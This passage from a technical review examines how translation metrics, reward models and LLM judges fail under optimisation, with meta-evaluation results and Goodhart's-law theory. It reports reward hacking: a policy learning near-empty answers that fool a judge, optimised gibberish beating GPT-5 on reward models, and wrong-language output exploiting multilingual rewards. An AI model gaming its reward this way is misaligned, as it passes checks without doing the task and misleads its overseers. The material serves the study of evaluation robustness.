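With 30 translations of each text, an observed correlation near zero could easily be off by 0.35 in either direction. The narrower range can therefore explain most of the drop, though BERTScore did slightly worse than the narrower range would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the treatise had two published references, while the recipes had one that the team wrote.

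The high correlations on the recipes also depend heavily on two of the ten passages, which were full of rare drug names and which all three LLMs translated badly. The experts scored those two passages 57 points lower than the other recipe passages on average, while COMET scored them only 4.8 points lower. COMET gave 73 out of 100 to one translation that the experts gave 0. So a metric can correlate well with experts and still score a very bad translation far too high.

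### Older studies and the replies to them

In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, WMT organisers Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) recalculated the metrics' correlations as they discarded the worst systems step by step. For German–English, the correlations fell towards zero or below when only the four strongest systems remained.

Mathur and colleagues, who had shown how outliers inflate correlations, doubted that high quality caused the lower correlations among top systems. In the four language pairs where the best systems were close to human level, the correlation among top systems fell in two, held steady for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human level. They then computed correlations over fixed-size groups of systems, moving from the worst to the best, and found that the results for small groups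 were unstable throughout. Four similar systems, good or bad, are too few to show much about a metric.

Researchers had much the same argument about summarization metrics. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that researchers had tested these metrics on summaries from old competitions, which newer systems had surpassed. Metrics that behaved alike on the old summaries disagreed strongly on high-scoring ones. Peyrard had no human ratings of the high-scoring summaries and so couldn't tell which metric was right. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) replied with *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, which found the same disagreement in any narrow band of scores, including low ones.

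These replies make range restriction the most likely explanation for both alarms, but other evidence shows that unfamiliar outputs matter too. The most direct evidence comes from Sellam and colleagues' tests of BLEURT. They trained it on ratings increasingly skewed towards bad translations and tested it on translations skewed towards good ones. As the test translations improved, all the metrics' scores matched human ratings less closely, including those from a sentence-level version of BLEU, which has no training data. That part of the drop fits a narrower range. But a version of BLEURT without the extra training on artificial data fell much further and ended up below BLEU, while the full version fell behind the older metrics only in the most extreme test. So unfamiliar outputs can make a learned metric less accurate, in addition to the effect of the narrower range, and varied training data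 can largely protect against this.

Freitag and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they added human translations to the comparison, the metrics agreed less with people. The human translations were clearly better than the mach
 translations, so they widened the range of quality, which should have raised agreement. The metrics must have scored them too low, either because they differed from the machine output that most metrics are built and tested on, or because two good human translations can share few words.

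Summarization metrics had a similar problem with GPT-3. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found that people clearly preferred its news summaries to those of models trained specifically for summarization, but ROUGE scored GPT-3's much lower. Poor references were probably part of the reason. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), annotators rated the reference summaries in two standard datasets below the best models' output. But Goyal and colleagues found that metrics that don't use references were also unreliable on GPT-3's summaries, so better references wouldn't have fixed the whole problem.

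Metrics can also fail when the reference is better than every machine translation. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) tested eight LLMs on 500 passages from the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Human judges gave the published Japanese translation 4.27 out of 5 and the best model 3.89. Common metrics ranked the models unreliably and couldn't separate better from worse translations of single passages. Idioms and allusions are a likely reason, since a literal translation can look accurate but miss their meaning. People with different cultural backgrounds also disagreed about these translations, so the human scores were less certain than usual.

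### Choosing among good translations in 2026

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well metrics pick good translations. WMT's 2026 test set had no human references for ten language pairs, and the researchers set out to make substitutes for these pairs and six others. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, most of them under several prompts, which gave about 80,000 candidates. Three quality-estimation metrics, MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL, scored the candidates. A program then kept one candidate per document, and GPT-5.5 edited the choice where necessary.

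Across all the candidates, the three metrics' scores correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87. Kanojia and colleagues attribute this agreement to the metrics separating usable translations from broken ones. To test the metrics on good translations, they took the translation people had rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT's 2025 test.

| Metric | Correlation with human scores, best translations only | Pairs ordered correctly, all translations |
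|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.495 | 58.3% |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.166 | 55.9% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.071 | 56.6% |

The first column probably makes MetricX look too good and the others too bad. It appears to pool seven language pairs, even though human scores for different languages aren't comparable. For example, the best Icelandic translations average 83.4 and the best Chinese ones 98.9. MetricX's averages for the seven pairs have a correlation of about 0.8 with the human averages, while the other two metrics' averages tend to fall as the human averages rise. When Kanojia and colleagues looked within each language pair and included weaker translations, MetricX's correlation averaged only 0.346. The best translations cover a narrower range of quality, which should make their correlation lower than that. It is higher, which suggests that differences between languages are inflating it.

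The pairwise accuracies are a safer guide. All three metrics did only a little better than guessing, even on the full set.

People aren't much better at ranking translations of similar quality. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) had ten professional annotators score three translations of each of 217 Chinese and English texts. Experts then corrected those scores, and the team used the corrected scores as the reference, which should have favoured the annotators. Even so, the annotators ordered only 54.7% of pairs correctly on average, and the best ordered 61.3%. The team's LLM judge ordered 59.9% correctly, a higher share than seven of the ten annotators. A metric that gets 58% of such pairs right may therefore be about as accurate as a single rater, though the two studies used different translations.

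Kanojia and colleagues found that xCOMET made mistakes on good text that a narrow range of quality among the candidates can't explain. xCOMET, which also marks errors, flagged 6.77 errors per paragraph in the best translations, where annotators had marked 0.72. On the subset where annotators had marked at least one error, only about a fifth of xCOMET's flags overlapped with an annotator's.

The most striking failure was choosing documents in the wrong language. The initial program, which combined the MetricX and CometKiwi rankings, did this 145 times out of 3,277. The language identifier flagged another nine choices, but these were false alarms because it had mistaken Indonesian for Malay.

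| Target language | Documents | Wrong language chosen | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | Ukrainian |
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | Russian |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | Russian |

In one case, the prompt asked for a Kazakh translation of an old film transcript, and one model replied in fluent Russian. All three metrics gave the Russian version the best score. On MetricX, where lower is better, it scored 1.65, while the Kazakh version that should have won scored 2.58.

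CometKiwi reads only the source and the translation, so its input doesn't specify the target language. A human reference would have supplied that information. MBR decoding, which compares candidates with one another, only partly made up for the missing reference and left 87 documents flagged. If several models make the same mistake, their outputs raise each other's scores.

Kanojia and colleagues solved the problem outside the metrics. They converted each candidate's score to standard deviations from the average for its document and subtracted up to 3 points when the identifier detected the wrong language. The Russian film dialogue fell from 0.82 to −2.18, and the Kazakh version won with 0.71. No document in the wrong language remained in the final set. This kind of fix is effective, but only against failures that someone has thought to check for.

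In later human ratings, the translations the program had kept from GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within two points of the strongest systems in the competition. Those it had kept from open models specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points lower, and 24 points lower for spoken material. Yet one of these specialised models, TranslateGemma, had the best average MetricX score in 11 of the 16 language pairs. Harder documents don't explain the gap, since Gemini's translations scored about the same in both groups. The metrics ranked clearly worse translations above better ones, rather than just failing to separate translations of similar quality.

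### The 2026 metrics competition

WMT's results were higher in 2026 than in 2025, which would not be expected if metrics simply got worse as systems improved. The 2026 figures come from the competition's findings paper, again by a team led by Lavie, and *Hy-MT3* reproduces them. System-level agreement is soft pairwise accuracy in both years. The segment-level figure for 2026 is the correlation between score differences for translations that a rater saw on the same screen.

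| Scorer | System level, 2025 | System level, 2026 | Segment level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (LLM judge) | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (LLM judge) | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | 0.784 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET-XXL | – | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

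COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 are the same models in both years, so they can't have improved, but the test changed. The 2026 figures cover eight language pairs, half of which were not in the 2025 competition, and raters used the side-by-side version of ESA. In 2025 the organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate, but for 2026 WMT planned to have people rate all of them. Each of these changes could raise agreement by widening the range of quality or reducing noise in the human scores. We can therefore conclude little about the metrics from the rise, but it does show that better systems don't automatically bring lower correlations.

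As in 2025, the character-matching metric chrF beat COMET-22 at system level, although WMT's 2022 advice was to prefer neural metrics. It also beat xCOMET-XXL. At segment level, COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF.

The references are an obvious possible cause. WMT (2026) announced that, unlike in earlier years, its references would be either machine translations corrected by people or translations generated and selected by programs. WMT labelled each reference by type and used one type per language pair. The published averages combine all eight pairs, so they can't show how chrF did with each type.

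Both kinds of reference can distort a string metric's scores. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) tested systems that correct machine translations, scoring their output against human corrections. For three of four Indian languages, the unedited machine translation scored better than any system's output. In Marathi, its score on a character-based error measure was 26.1, compared with 36.5 for the best system. Human correctors often change little or nothing, so a reference made this way favours text that resembles the original machine output. The exception was Hindi, where correctors had changed almost every sentence.

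Machine-made references can also favour the model that wrote them. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the references that Kanojia and colleagues built. Its competition entry got the highest chrF score against those references, but human raters placed it eighth.

Still, references of this kind probably don't explain most of chrF's success. Kanojia and colleagues had 1,363 segments for which a human translation from scratch was also available. They ranked 30 systems by chrF against each set of references, and the rankings agreed with people's almost equally well, with a tau of 0.83 for the machine-made references and 0.82 for the human ones. And in 2025, when all the references were human translations from scratch, chrF beat COMET-22 by a wider margin, 0.080 compared with 0.028 in 2026. (Most of the 2025 gap disappeared when Lavie and colleagues left out systems whose developers might have tuned them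 on metrics.)

The LLM judges at the top of the table used no references, so reference quality can't have affected their scores. Their lead over chrF was much larger for single segments than for whole systems. Agreement on strong modern translations can evidently be high, so an old learned metric's trouble with them doesn't mean that every automatic scorer will share it.

### Reward models when the policy changes

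An ordinary reward model doesn't use a reference, so weak references can't harm it, but the other two causes can. Its accuracy on pairs falls when the two responses are closer in quality, even if the reward model hasn't changed. Suppose each of its scores has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. It will order two responses correctly 92% of the time if their true quality differs by 20 points, and 64% of the time if it differs by 5.

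When Meta trained its *Llama 2* chatbot, annotators chose the better of two responses and recorded how much better it was (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). On Meta's helpfulness data, the reward model trained for helpfulness agreed with annotators on about 81% of pairs when they had called one response significantly better, but on only 55% when they had called it negligibly better. The share of near-equal pairs grew as the chatbot improved over successive rounds, so the reward model's average accuracy on new data would have tended to fall even if the new responses had resembled its training data. Some of the errors on close pairs must also come from the annotators, who would not always make the same choice again.

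Touvron and colleagues said they retrained because of unfamiliar outputs. They collected new comparisons every week, using the latest versions of the chatbot, and warned that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly without such data. They didn't report how far an old reward model's accuracy fell. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had already adopted a weekly cycle at Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They did measure a related problem, finding that their reward models' confidence became less trustworthy when both responses had high scores.

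Razin and colleagues' experiment with Pythia measures the effect of unfamiliarity more cleanly. They trained one reward model only on the policy's own outputs and another only on other models' outputs. Each was more accurate than the other on the kind of output it was trained on, by 7 points in one case and 13 in the other. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of outputs can't produce that pattern. But the experiment used another reward model in place of human judges. It also used outputs from the policy before training, so it doesn't show what happens to accuracy as a policy moves away from its starting point.

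*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2023) also found that reward models were less accurate on unfamiliar text. Accuracy fell more with unfamiliar responses than with unfamiliar prompts. This matters for reinforcement learning, which usually keeps the prompts the same and changes the responses.

Later studies mostly assume this deterioration and try to counter it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for RLHF* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble what the current policy writes. It reports a more accurate reward model and a better final policy, without new human labels. This is good evidence that the changing policy causes part of the problem, because the correction targets only that change.

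*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining on fresh samples. Over successive rounds, the reward models came closer to the preferences they were supposed to learn, and overoptimization tended to decrease, but each extra round helped less. Here, too, a program simulated the human preferences. Real annotators might find later rounds harder to judge, as the growing share of near-equal pairs at Meta suggests. If so, each new label would improve the reward model less.

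The failure that Kanojia and colleagues found in translation metrics has also appeared in training. They cite *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), in which a policy could exploit multilingual reward models by writing in the wrong language. Retraining the reward models on fresh samples might correct this quickly, because the samples would include text in the wrong language and a human annotator would reject it. A fault that annotators overlook would take longer to correct.

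Solid evidence shows that reward models do worse on close pairs and on unfamiliar responses. Estimates of how quickly a reward model loses accuracy during an ordinary training run still rest largely on assumption. To measure this, researchers would need to keep a reward model fixed, have people compare outputs from successive stages of training, and check the model's accuracy on pairs that people consider equally far apart in quality. None of these studies did all three with human judges, so developers who retrain their reward models every week, or every few thousand steps, choose the interval mainly by experience.

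## Tests with planted errors and adversarial text

Correlation studies and benchmarks show how a scorer handles the mistakes that systems happen to make. Researchers can examine one weakness at a time by planting an error in a good text or searching for a bad text that the scorer rates highly. They then check whether the score responds as a person's would.

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a simple version of the planted-error test. They took sentences with two human translations, scored the first against the second, then damaged the first and scored it again. A metric fails if the damaged version scores at least as well as the original. The score should also fall further as the damage increases, so cutting 20% of a translation should lower it more than cutting 10%. Failures are easy to interpret because only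 one thing changes, but researchers can only test for errors they have thought of.

Researchers can also search for a metric's weaknesses without guessing them in advance. They use MBR decoding or reinforcement learning to raise the score, then read the texts that score best.

### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used both methods on COMET. For each sentence, they sampled 100 translations between German and English and used COMET to pick the one most similar to the rest. One chosen translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band. They checked all the numbers and found genuine errors in 4.4% of them when picking translations with BLEU, 4.6% with the character-matching metric chrF++, and 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET. The error rate was 16.6% with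 the 2021 version, even though its developers had fitted it to MQM ratings.

They then planted errors to find out why. The table shows how much each change lowered COMET's average score for an English–German reference translation measured against the 100 samples.

| Change | In a number | In a name | In another noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character replaced | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.180 |
| Whole item replaced | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.347 |

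A wrong letter in a noun lowered the COMET score about 16 times as much as a wrong digit, although readers can usually work out a misspelled word but not the correct date. The scores of two good human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, ten times the penalty for a wrong digit. A candidate with a wrong number can therefore outscore a correct one just because COMET scores its wording slightly higher. Penalties were larger when COMET compared the text with human references, but errors in numbers were still penalized least: 0.068 on average, compared with 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns.

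This did not show up in an earlier test, from 2021, in which WMT's organisers compared correct translations with ones containing swapped numbers. COMET mostly scored the correct ones higher, but the test checked only the order of the scores. In real use, candidate translations differ in many ways at once, so the size of the penalty for an error also matters.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to fix the problem by adding about 61,000 synthetic examples to COMET's 640,000 training examples. The synthetic examples contained wrong numbers and names, and the researchers lowered the human scores attached to them. With the largest reduction, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to the same changes in nouns, but it still penalized replaced digits too little. On English–German, the F1 score for matching numbers in the translations COMET chose rose from 89.1% to 90.2%,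 compared with 93.4% for translations chosen with chrF++. The retrained metric agreed with human rankings of systems about as well as before, so ordinary meta-evaluation would hardly have detected the original fault or the improvement.

They suspect that COMET's pretrained network represents different numbers almost identically, and that further training doesn't easily correct this. Their study covers one metric and one language pair. Normal decoding produced fewer wrong numbers than sampling did, so the weakness probably does less harm when COMET is used only to evaluate finished systems.

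### Missing endings and copied text

Most metrics passed most of He and colleagues' tests, but several failed when the end of a text was missing. On news summaries, cutting the end didn't reliably lower BERTScore's combined score for precision and recall. Summaries of the same article tend to overlap most in their opening sentences, so removing the rest raised precision enough to offset the loss of recall. A reward model that doesn't use a reference should not have this problem. But COMET-QE, an early version of COMET that doesn't use references, also failed the truncation test, so references can't be the only cause of these failures.

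BARTScore had a different problem because it uses a language model's probabilities as the score. Repeating a summary's last four words 30 times raised its score from −2.98 to −2.35, where higher is better, because language models assign high probability to repeated text. When He and colleagues built versions of BARTScore on two different language models, each version also gave higher scores to summaries from models in its own family. Direct Preference Optimization's implicit reward uses probabilities too, but it divides by the original model's probability, which may cancel some of these effects.

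Copying the source text instead of translating it was a more worrying problem for quality-estimation metrics, which use no reference translation, because a copy preserves the meaning perfectly. He et al. found that COMET-QE scored copied German text at 0.126, higher than the 0.114 it gave a human translation into English. Ordinary COMET, which does use a reference, scored the copy at −0.079 and the human translation at 0.531.

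Some systems in WMT's 2025 competition had copied large parts of the source text, so the organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, checked whether the newer CometKiwi-XL had the same weakness.

| Text scored by CometKiwi-XL | Score |
|---|---|
| Reference translation | 0.55 |
| First quarter copied from the source, rest from the reference | 0.46 |
| First half copied, rest from the reference | 0.38 |
| First half of the reference, nothing else | 0.38 |
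| Source text only | 0.23 |

CometKiwi didn't show the feared weakness. More copying lowered its score, and copying half the text lowered it about as much as leaving half out. He et al. had attributed COMET-QE's failure to its lack of a check on the output's language, but CometKiwi has no such check either, so that can't be the full explanation. The result doesn't cover fluent translations into the wrong language. Kocmi et al. describe these as a common pitfall for QE metrics, and CometKiwi-XL failed on them in *In the Blind* (Kanojia et al., 2026).

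### Empty replies that score well

ADEM, introduced in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), may be the metric closest to a chatbot's reward model. It was fitted to human ratings and scores replies in a conversation from 1 to 5. It agreed with people much better than BLEU did, but *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that it took little of a reply into account.

The tests started with real Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM gave these replies a mean score of 2.75, and reversing their word order did not change the mean. Individual scores did change, but almost at random, with the reversed reply scoring higher than the original 49% of the time. Using the conversation itself as the reply raised the mean to 3.03. One cheerful, generic greeting averaged 3.18 and scored higher than the real reply in 87% of conversations.

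ADEM's formula helps explain this. For a given conversation and reference reply, the score is

a · v − b

where v is the vector for the reply, and a and b don't depend on the reply. The score rises whenever v moves in the direction of a, whether or not the reply makes sense. Sai and colleagues exploited this by searching a database of 470,000 tweets for high-scoring replies. The best ones averaged 3.93 on ADEM, while people gave ADEM's top choices an average of 1.9. An ordinary reward model's last layer has the same form, although it computes v from the prompt and response together with a much larger network.

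Generic text has also done well on other metrics. Researchers have found "universal" translations that score well on BLEURT whatever the source. In He and colleagues' tests, UniEval, a summarization metric that has a language model answer yes-or-no questions about a summary, gave human summaries 0.864. It gave 0.905 to a text that contained only praise for itself. That text scored low on ROUGE-L because it shared few words with the references.

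LLM judges have the same weakness, and giving them a reference answer doesn't always prevent it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the answer. Each response was just a punctuation mark, a blank space, or a phrase that announces a solution without giving one. The table shows how often judges accepted ten such responses on a set of general questions.

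| Judge | Average of the ten | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Within the Qwen family, the larger judge was wrong far more often. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. The two best judges nearly always rejected the empty responses on these questions, but o1 accepted one of those responses 10.8% of the time on another set. Today's judges are much stronger, so the exact rates are out of date. But a judge that accepts a worthless response 1% of the time may still be dangerous as a training target, even if it is good enough for measurement.

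### Gibberish

Some metrics have rated nonsense above real writing. He et al. strung together common four-word phrases at random and scored the result by its perplexity under GPT-2 (how hard the text is for the model to predict). On a scale where higher is better, the nonsense scored −4.5 and real Wikipedia text −25.6. Translation and summarization metrics didn't have this problem. He et al. suggest that random phrases align too poorly with the source or reference text to score well, so comparing against such a text seems to offer some protection.

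A reward model can compare a response only with the prompt. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested two of Skywork's reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader. They trained a language model to raise the reward while scrambling its output, so the reward model received meaningless text. The table gives average rewards, with ranges covering two ways of scrambling.

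| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish found by search | 33.6 to 43.8 | 14.8 to 16.9 |

In the strongest attack, all 800 gibberish responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random gibberish scored badly, as it should, so both reward models would have passed a planted-error test, and only the adversarial search revealed the weakness. In one attack on the Llama-based model, the average reward was about 7 after 1,792 tokens but exceeded 30 after 2,048, so a test that cut responses short would have missed the problem.

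### Length

Metrics and reward models are both sensitive to length, but not always in the same direction. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QE metrics on professional translations into ten languages, which they treated as error-free. They scored the first segment of a document, then the first two, and so on up to five. Scores should have stayed flat, but all six scorers scored longer passages lower in every language. On a 100-point scale, CometKiwi's score fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points, MetricX-24's by 4 to 8, and one LLM judge's by up to 13.5. A minor MQM error is worth 4 points on that scale, so adding a few correct sentences could lower a score as much as one or more minor errors would.

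Researchers traced MetricX-24's bias against long translations to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors. A metric trained on such data can learn to predict errors from a text's length instead of detecting them.

Their second experiment is closer to best-of-n. They collected 1,759 pairs of translations of the same text, with one translation longer than the other. Two professional annotators had each judged the translations in every pair equal in quality. An unbiased scorer would favour the shorter one 50% of the time.

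| Scorer | Favours shorter, from English | Favours shorter, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (LLM judge) | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (LLM judge) | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The learned metrics tended to favor shorter translations, and Gemini tended to favor longer ones. Most of these biases were small, and they varied a lot between languages.

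Chatbot reward models usually lean the other way, towards longer answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that reward models and LLM judges preferred the padded version of an answer 60.1% of the time. But the direction varies among reward models too. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models clearly favoured shorter responses on mathematical reasoning. The metrics literature therefore gave good reason to expect a length bias, but it would have been a poor guide to the direction of that bias in a particular reward model.

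### Formatting, jargon and flattery

A chatbot can add bullet points, technical terms or compliments to its answer, but a translator who did so would depart from the source. Reward models can therefore have biases that rarely affect translation metrics. To measure these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested four reward models and three LLM judges on 100 pairs of answers per feature and had three people judge each pair.

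| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Lists | The models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time. Reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. |
| Jargon | Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of pairs. |
| Vagueness | Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of pairs. |
| Agreement with the user | LLM judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time and people about 50%. Reward models were close to people. |

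People liked the lists too, so the reward models' strong preference for them isn't necessarily an error. A policy could still learn to put everything in lists, including answers that would read better as prose. The preference for jargon is more clearly a fault, because the reward models seem to have turned a slight human preference into a strong one. In a sample of their training data, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had it.

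Across the five features, including length, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The models went against the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This is less bad than it sounds, because the pairs were meant to differ only in style and random choices would go against the majority on half of them. With 100 pairs per feature and only three votes per pair, some of the disagreement must also come from noise in the human judgments.

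Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test confident tone. Gehrmann cites work in which reward models preferred more confident-sounding answers, and *BiasReducer* (2026) lists confidence, length, formatting and agreement with the user among the attributes that can raise a reward without improving the answer.

Such preferences can outweigh the content of an answer. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, which controls for style. The best reward models score high on RM-Bench overall, which suggests that this weakness isn't inevitable. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measured how ten kinds of change to the text affected a range of reward models, and found that most had their own pattern of weaknesses. The largest effect was 0.13 for one Skywork model with 27 billion parameters and 0.52 for a 20-billion-parameter model from another family.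 A bias found in one reward model is therefore worth testing for in others, but can't be assumed to be there.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the style of answers while trying to keep the facts the same, so their results don't show whether reward models share COMET's weakness on wrong numbers and names. It is plausible that they do, but this needs a separate test.

### Whether training would find the weakness

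A planted error shows that a weakness exists, but a policy can exploit the weakness only if it produces text that triggers it. Suppose a policy writes high-scoring nonsense once in a million samples. A training run with 10,000 prompts and eight samples per prompt produces 80,000 samples, so it has only about an 8% chance of producing the nonsense. If the policy writes it once in 10,000 samples, the run should produce it about eight times, and each time training will make it more likely.

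The gibberish that scored well on Skywork's reward models is probably closer to the first case. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the attacking model's output and removed the KL penalty, whereas an ordinary policy starts out writing fluent text and developers usually keep the penalty. Their attack shows how wrong a leading reward model can be, but not that normal training would produce such gibberish.

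The near-empty answers are a clear example of the second case, because a policy found them before the researchers did. Zhao and colleagues were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge when the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write only the opening phrase of a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct. Models often begin their answers with such phrases, so the policy only had to learn to stop after them.

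Passing these tests doesn't prove that a scorer is safe either. BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, yet it agrees with human judgments less well than several metrics that failed some of them. They also warn that a metric can pass every test on their list and still have blind spots that nobody has thought to test. A policy in training can produce errors that aren't on the list. To estimate the risk for a particular policy, developers would need to know how often it already writes text that the scorer overrates and how much extra reward that text earns. Testing the scorer alone measures only the extra reward.

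## What theory says about selecting on an imperfect score

Picking outputs by a faulty score can still improve quality, even though planted-error tests show that scorers overrate some bad texts. Whether more selection helps, stops helping or does harm depends on how large the scorer's errors can get and how those errors relate to quality.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples about answer length come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

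- Regressional: the score is quality plus noise, so picking a high score also picks lucky noise. The best-scoring of 100 translations is probably good, but it is probably also one that the metric overrates.
- Extremal: selection reaches texts unlike those on which the relationship held. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model learns to reward length. A policy may then write answers so long that more length no longer helps.
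- Causal: something else causes both the high score and the quality. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the score. A team that knows which metric will decide whether people rate its translation system can tune the system on that metric.

The first variant is the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule to discount high scores by the amount of luck they probably contain. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because nobody has data from the region where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds.

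### When scores and quality are jointly normal

Let S be an output's score and Q its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the policy's average for a prompt. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is noise with mean 0 that is independent of S. Best-of-n looks only at S, so the noise in the chosen output still averages 0. The expected quality of the chosen output is therefore

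ρ × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

With ρ = 0.5, quality rises half as much as the score.

| Candidates (n) | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

The score overstates the gain, and the gap widens as n grows, but quality never falls. Multiplying every score by ρ would correct this without changing which candidate wins, so it helps a developer report the gain accurately but doesn't improve the output.

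Among the top 1% of scores, the correlation between score and quality drops from 0.50 to 0.18 because of range restriction, yet those outputs are still 1.33 standard deviations better than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this the benign case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and prove that it can occur even when the error is correlated with quality, as long as the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error does. A low correlation among the top-scoring outputs is therefore not a reason to stop optimizing.

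The derivation requires average quality to rise linearly with the score, up to the highest scores that selection reaches. It doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed, which text scores never exactly are. Linearity is plausible for the best of four ordinary translations, but much less plausible for a policy after thousands of training steps.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose half of a policy's translations are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and the score is quality plus an error unrelated to quality. The table shows the share of good translations among those scoring above a threshold, for three invented error distributions.

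| Score threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |

(The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. The chance of an error above x is e^(−x) in the exponential column and 1/x³, for x of at least 1, in the power-law column.)

A bad translation needs an error above 10 to score above 10, while a good one needs an error above 9. With normal errors, the smaller error is about 15,000 times as likely, so nearly everything above the threshold is good. With exponential errors, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely at any threshold, so stricter selection stops helping. With power-law errors, it is only 1.4 times as likely, and the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises. The highest scores then come mostly from large errors, which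 good and bad translations have about equally often.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show the same three patterns for quality that varies continuously. When quality has a maximum and errors follow a power law, they find that selection can start to do harm once the share of candidates kept falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1). Even with ρ = 0.99, that share is 14%, or roughly the best of seven. If quality has the heavier tail, the score remains an excellent guide, but this offers little reassurance for translation, where quality can't exceed that of a perfect translation.

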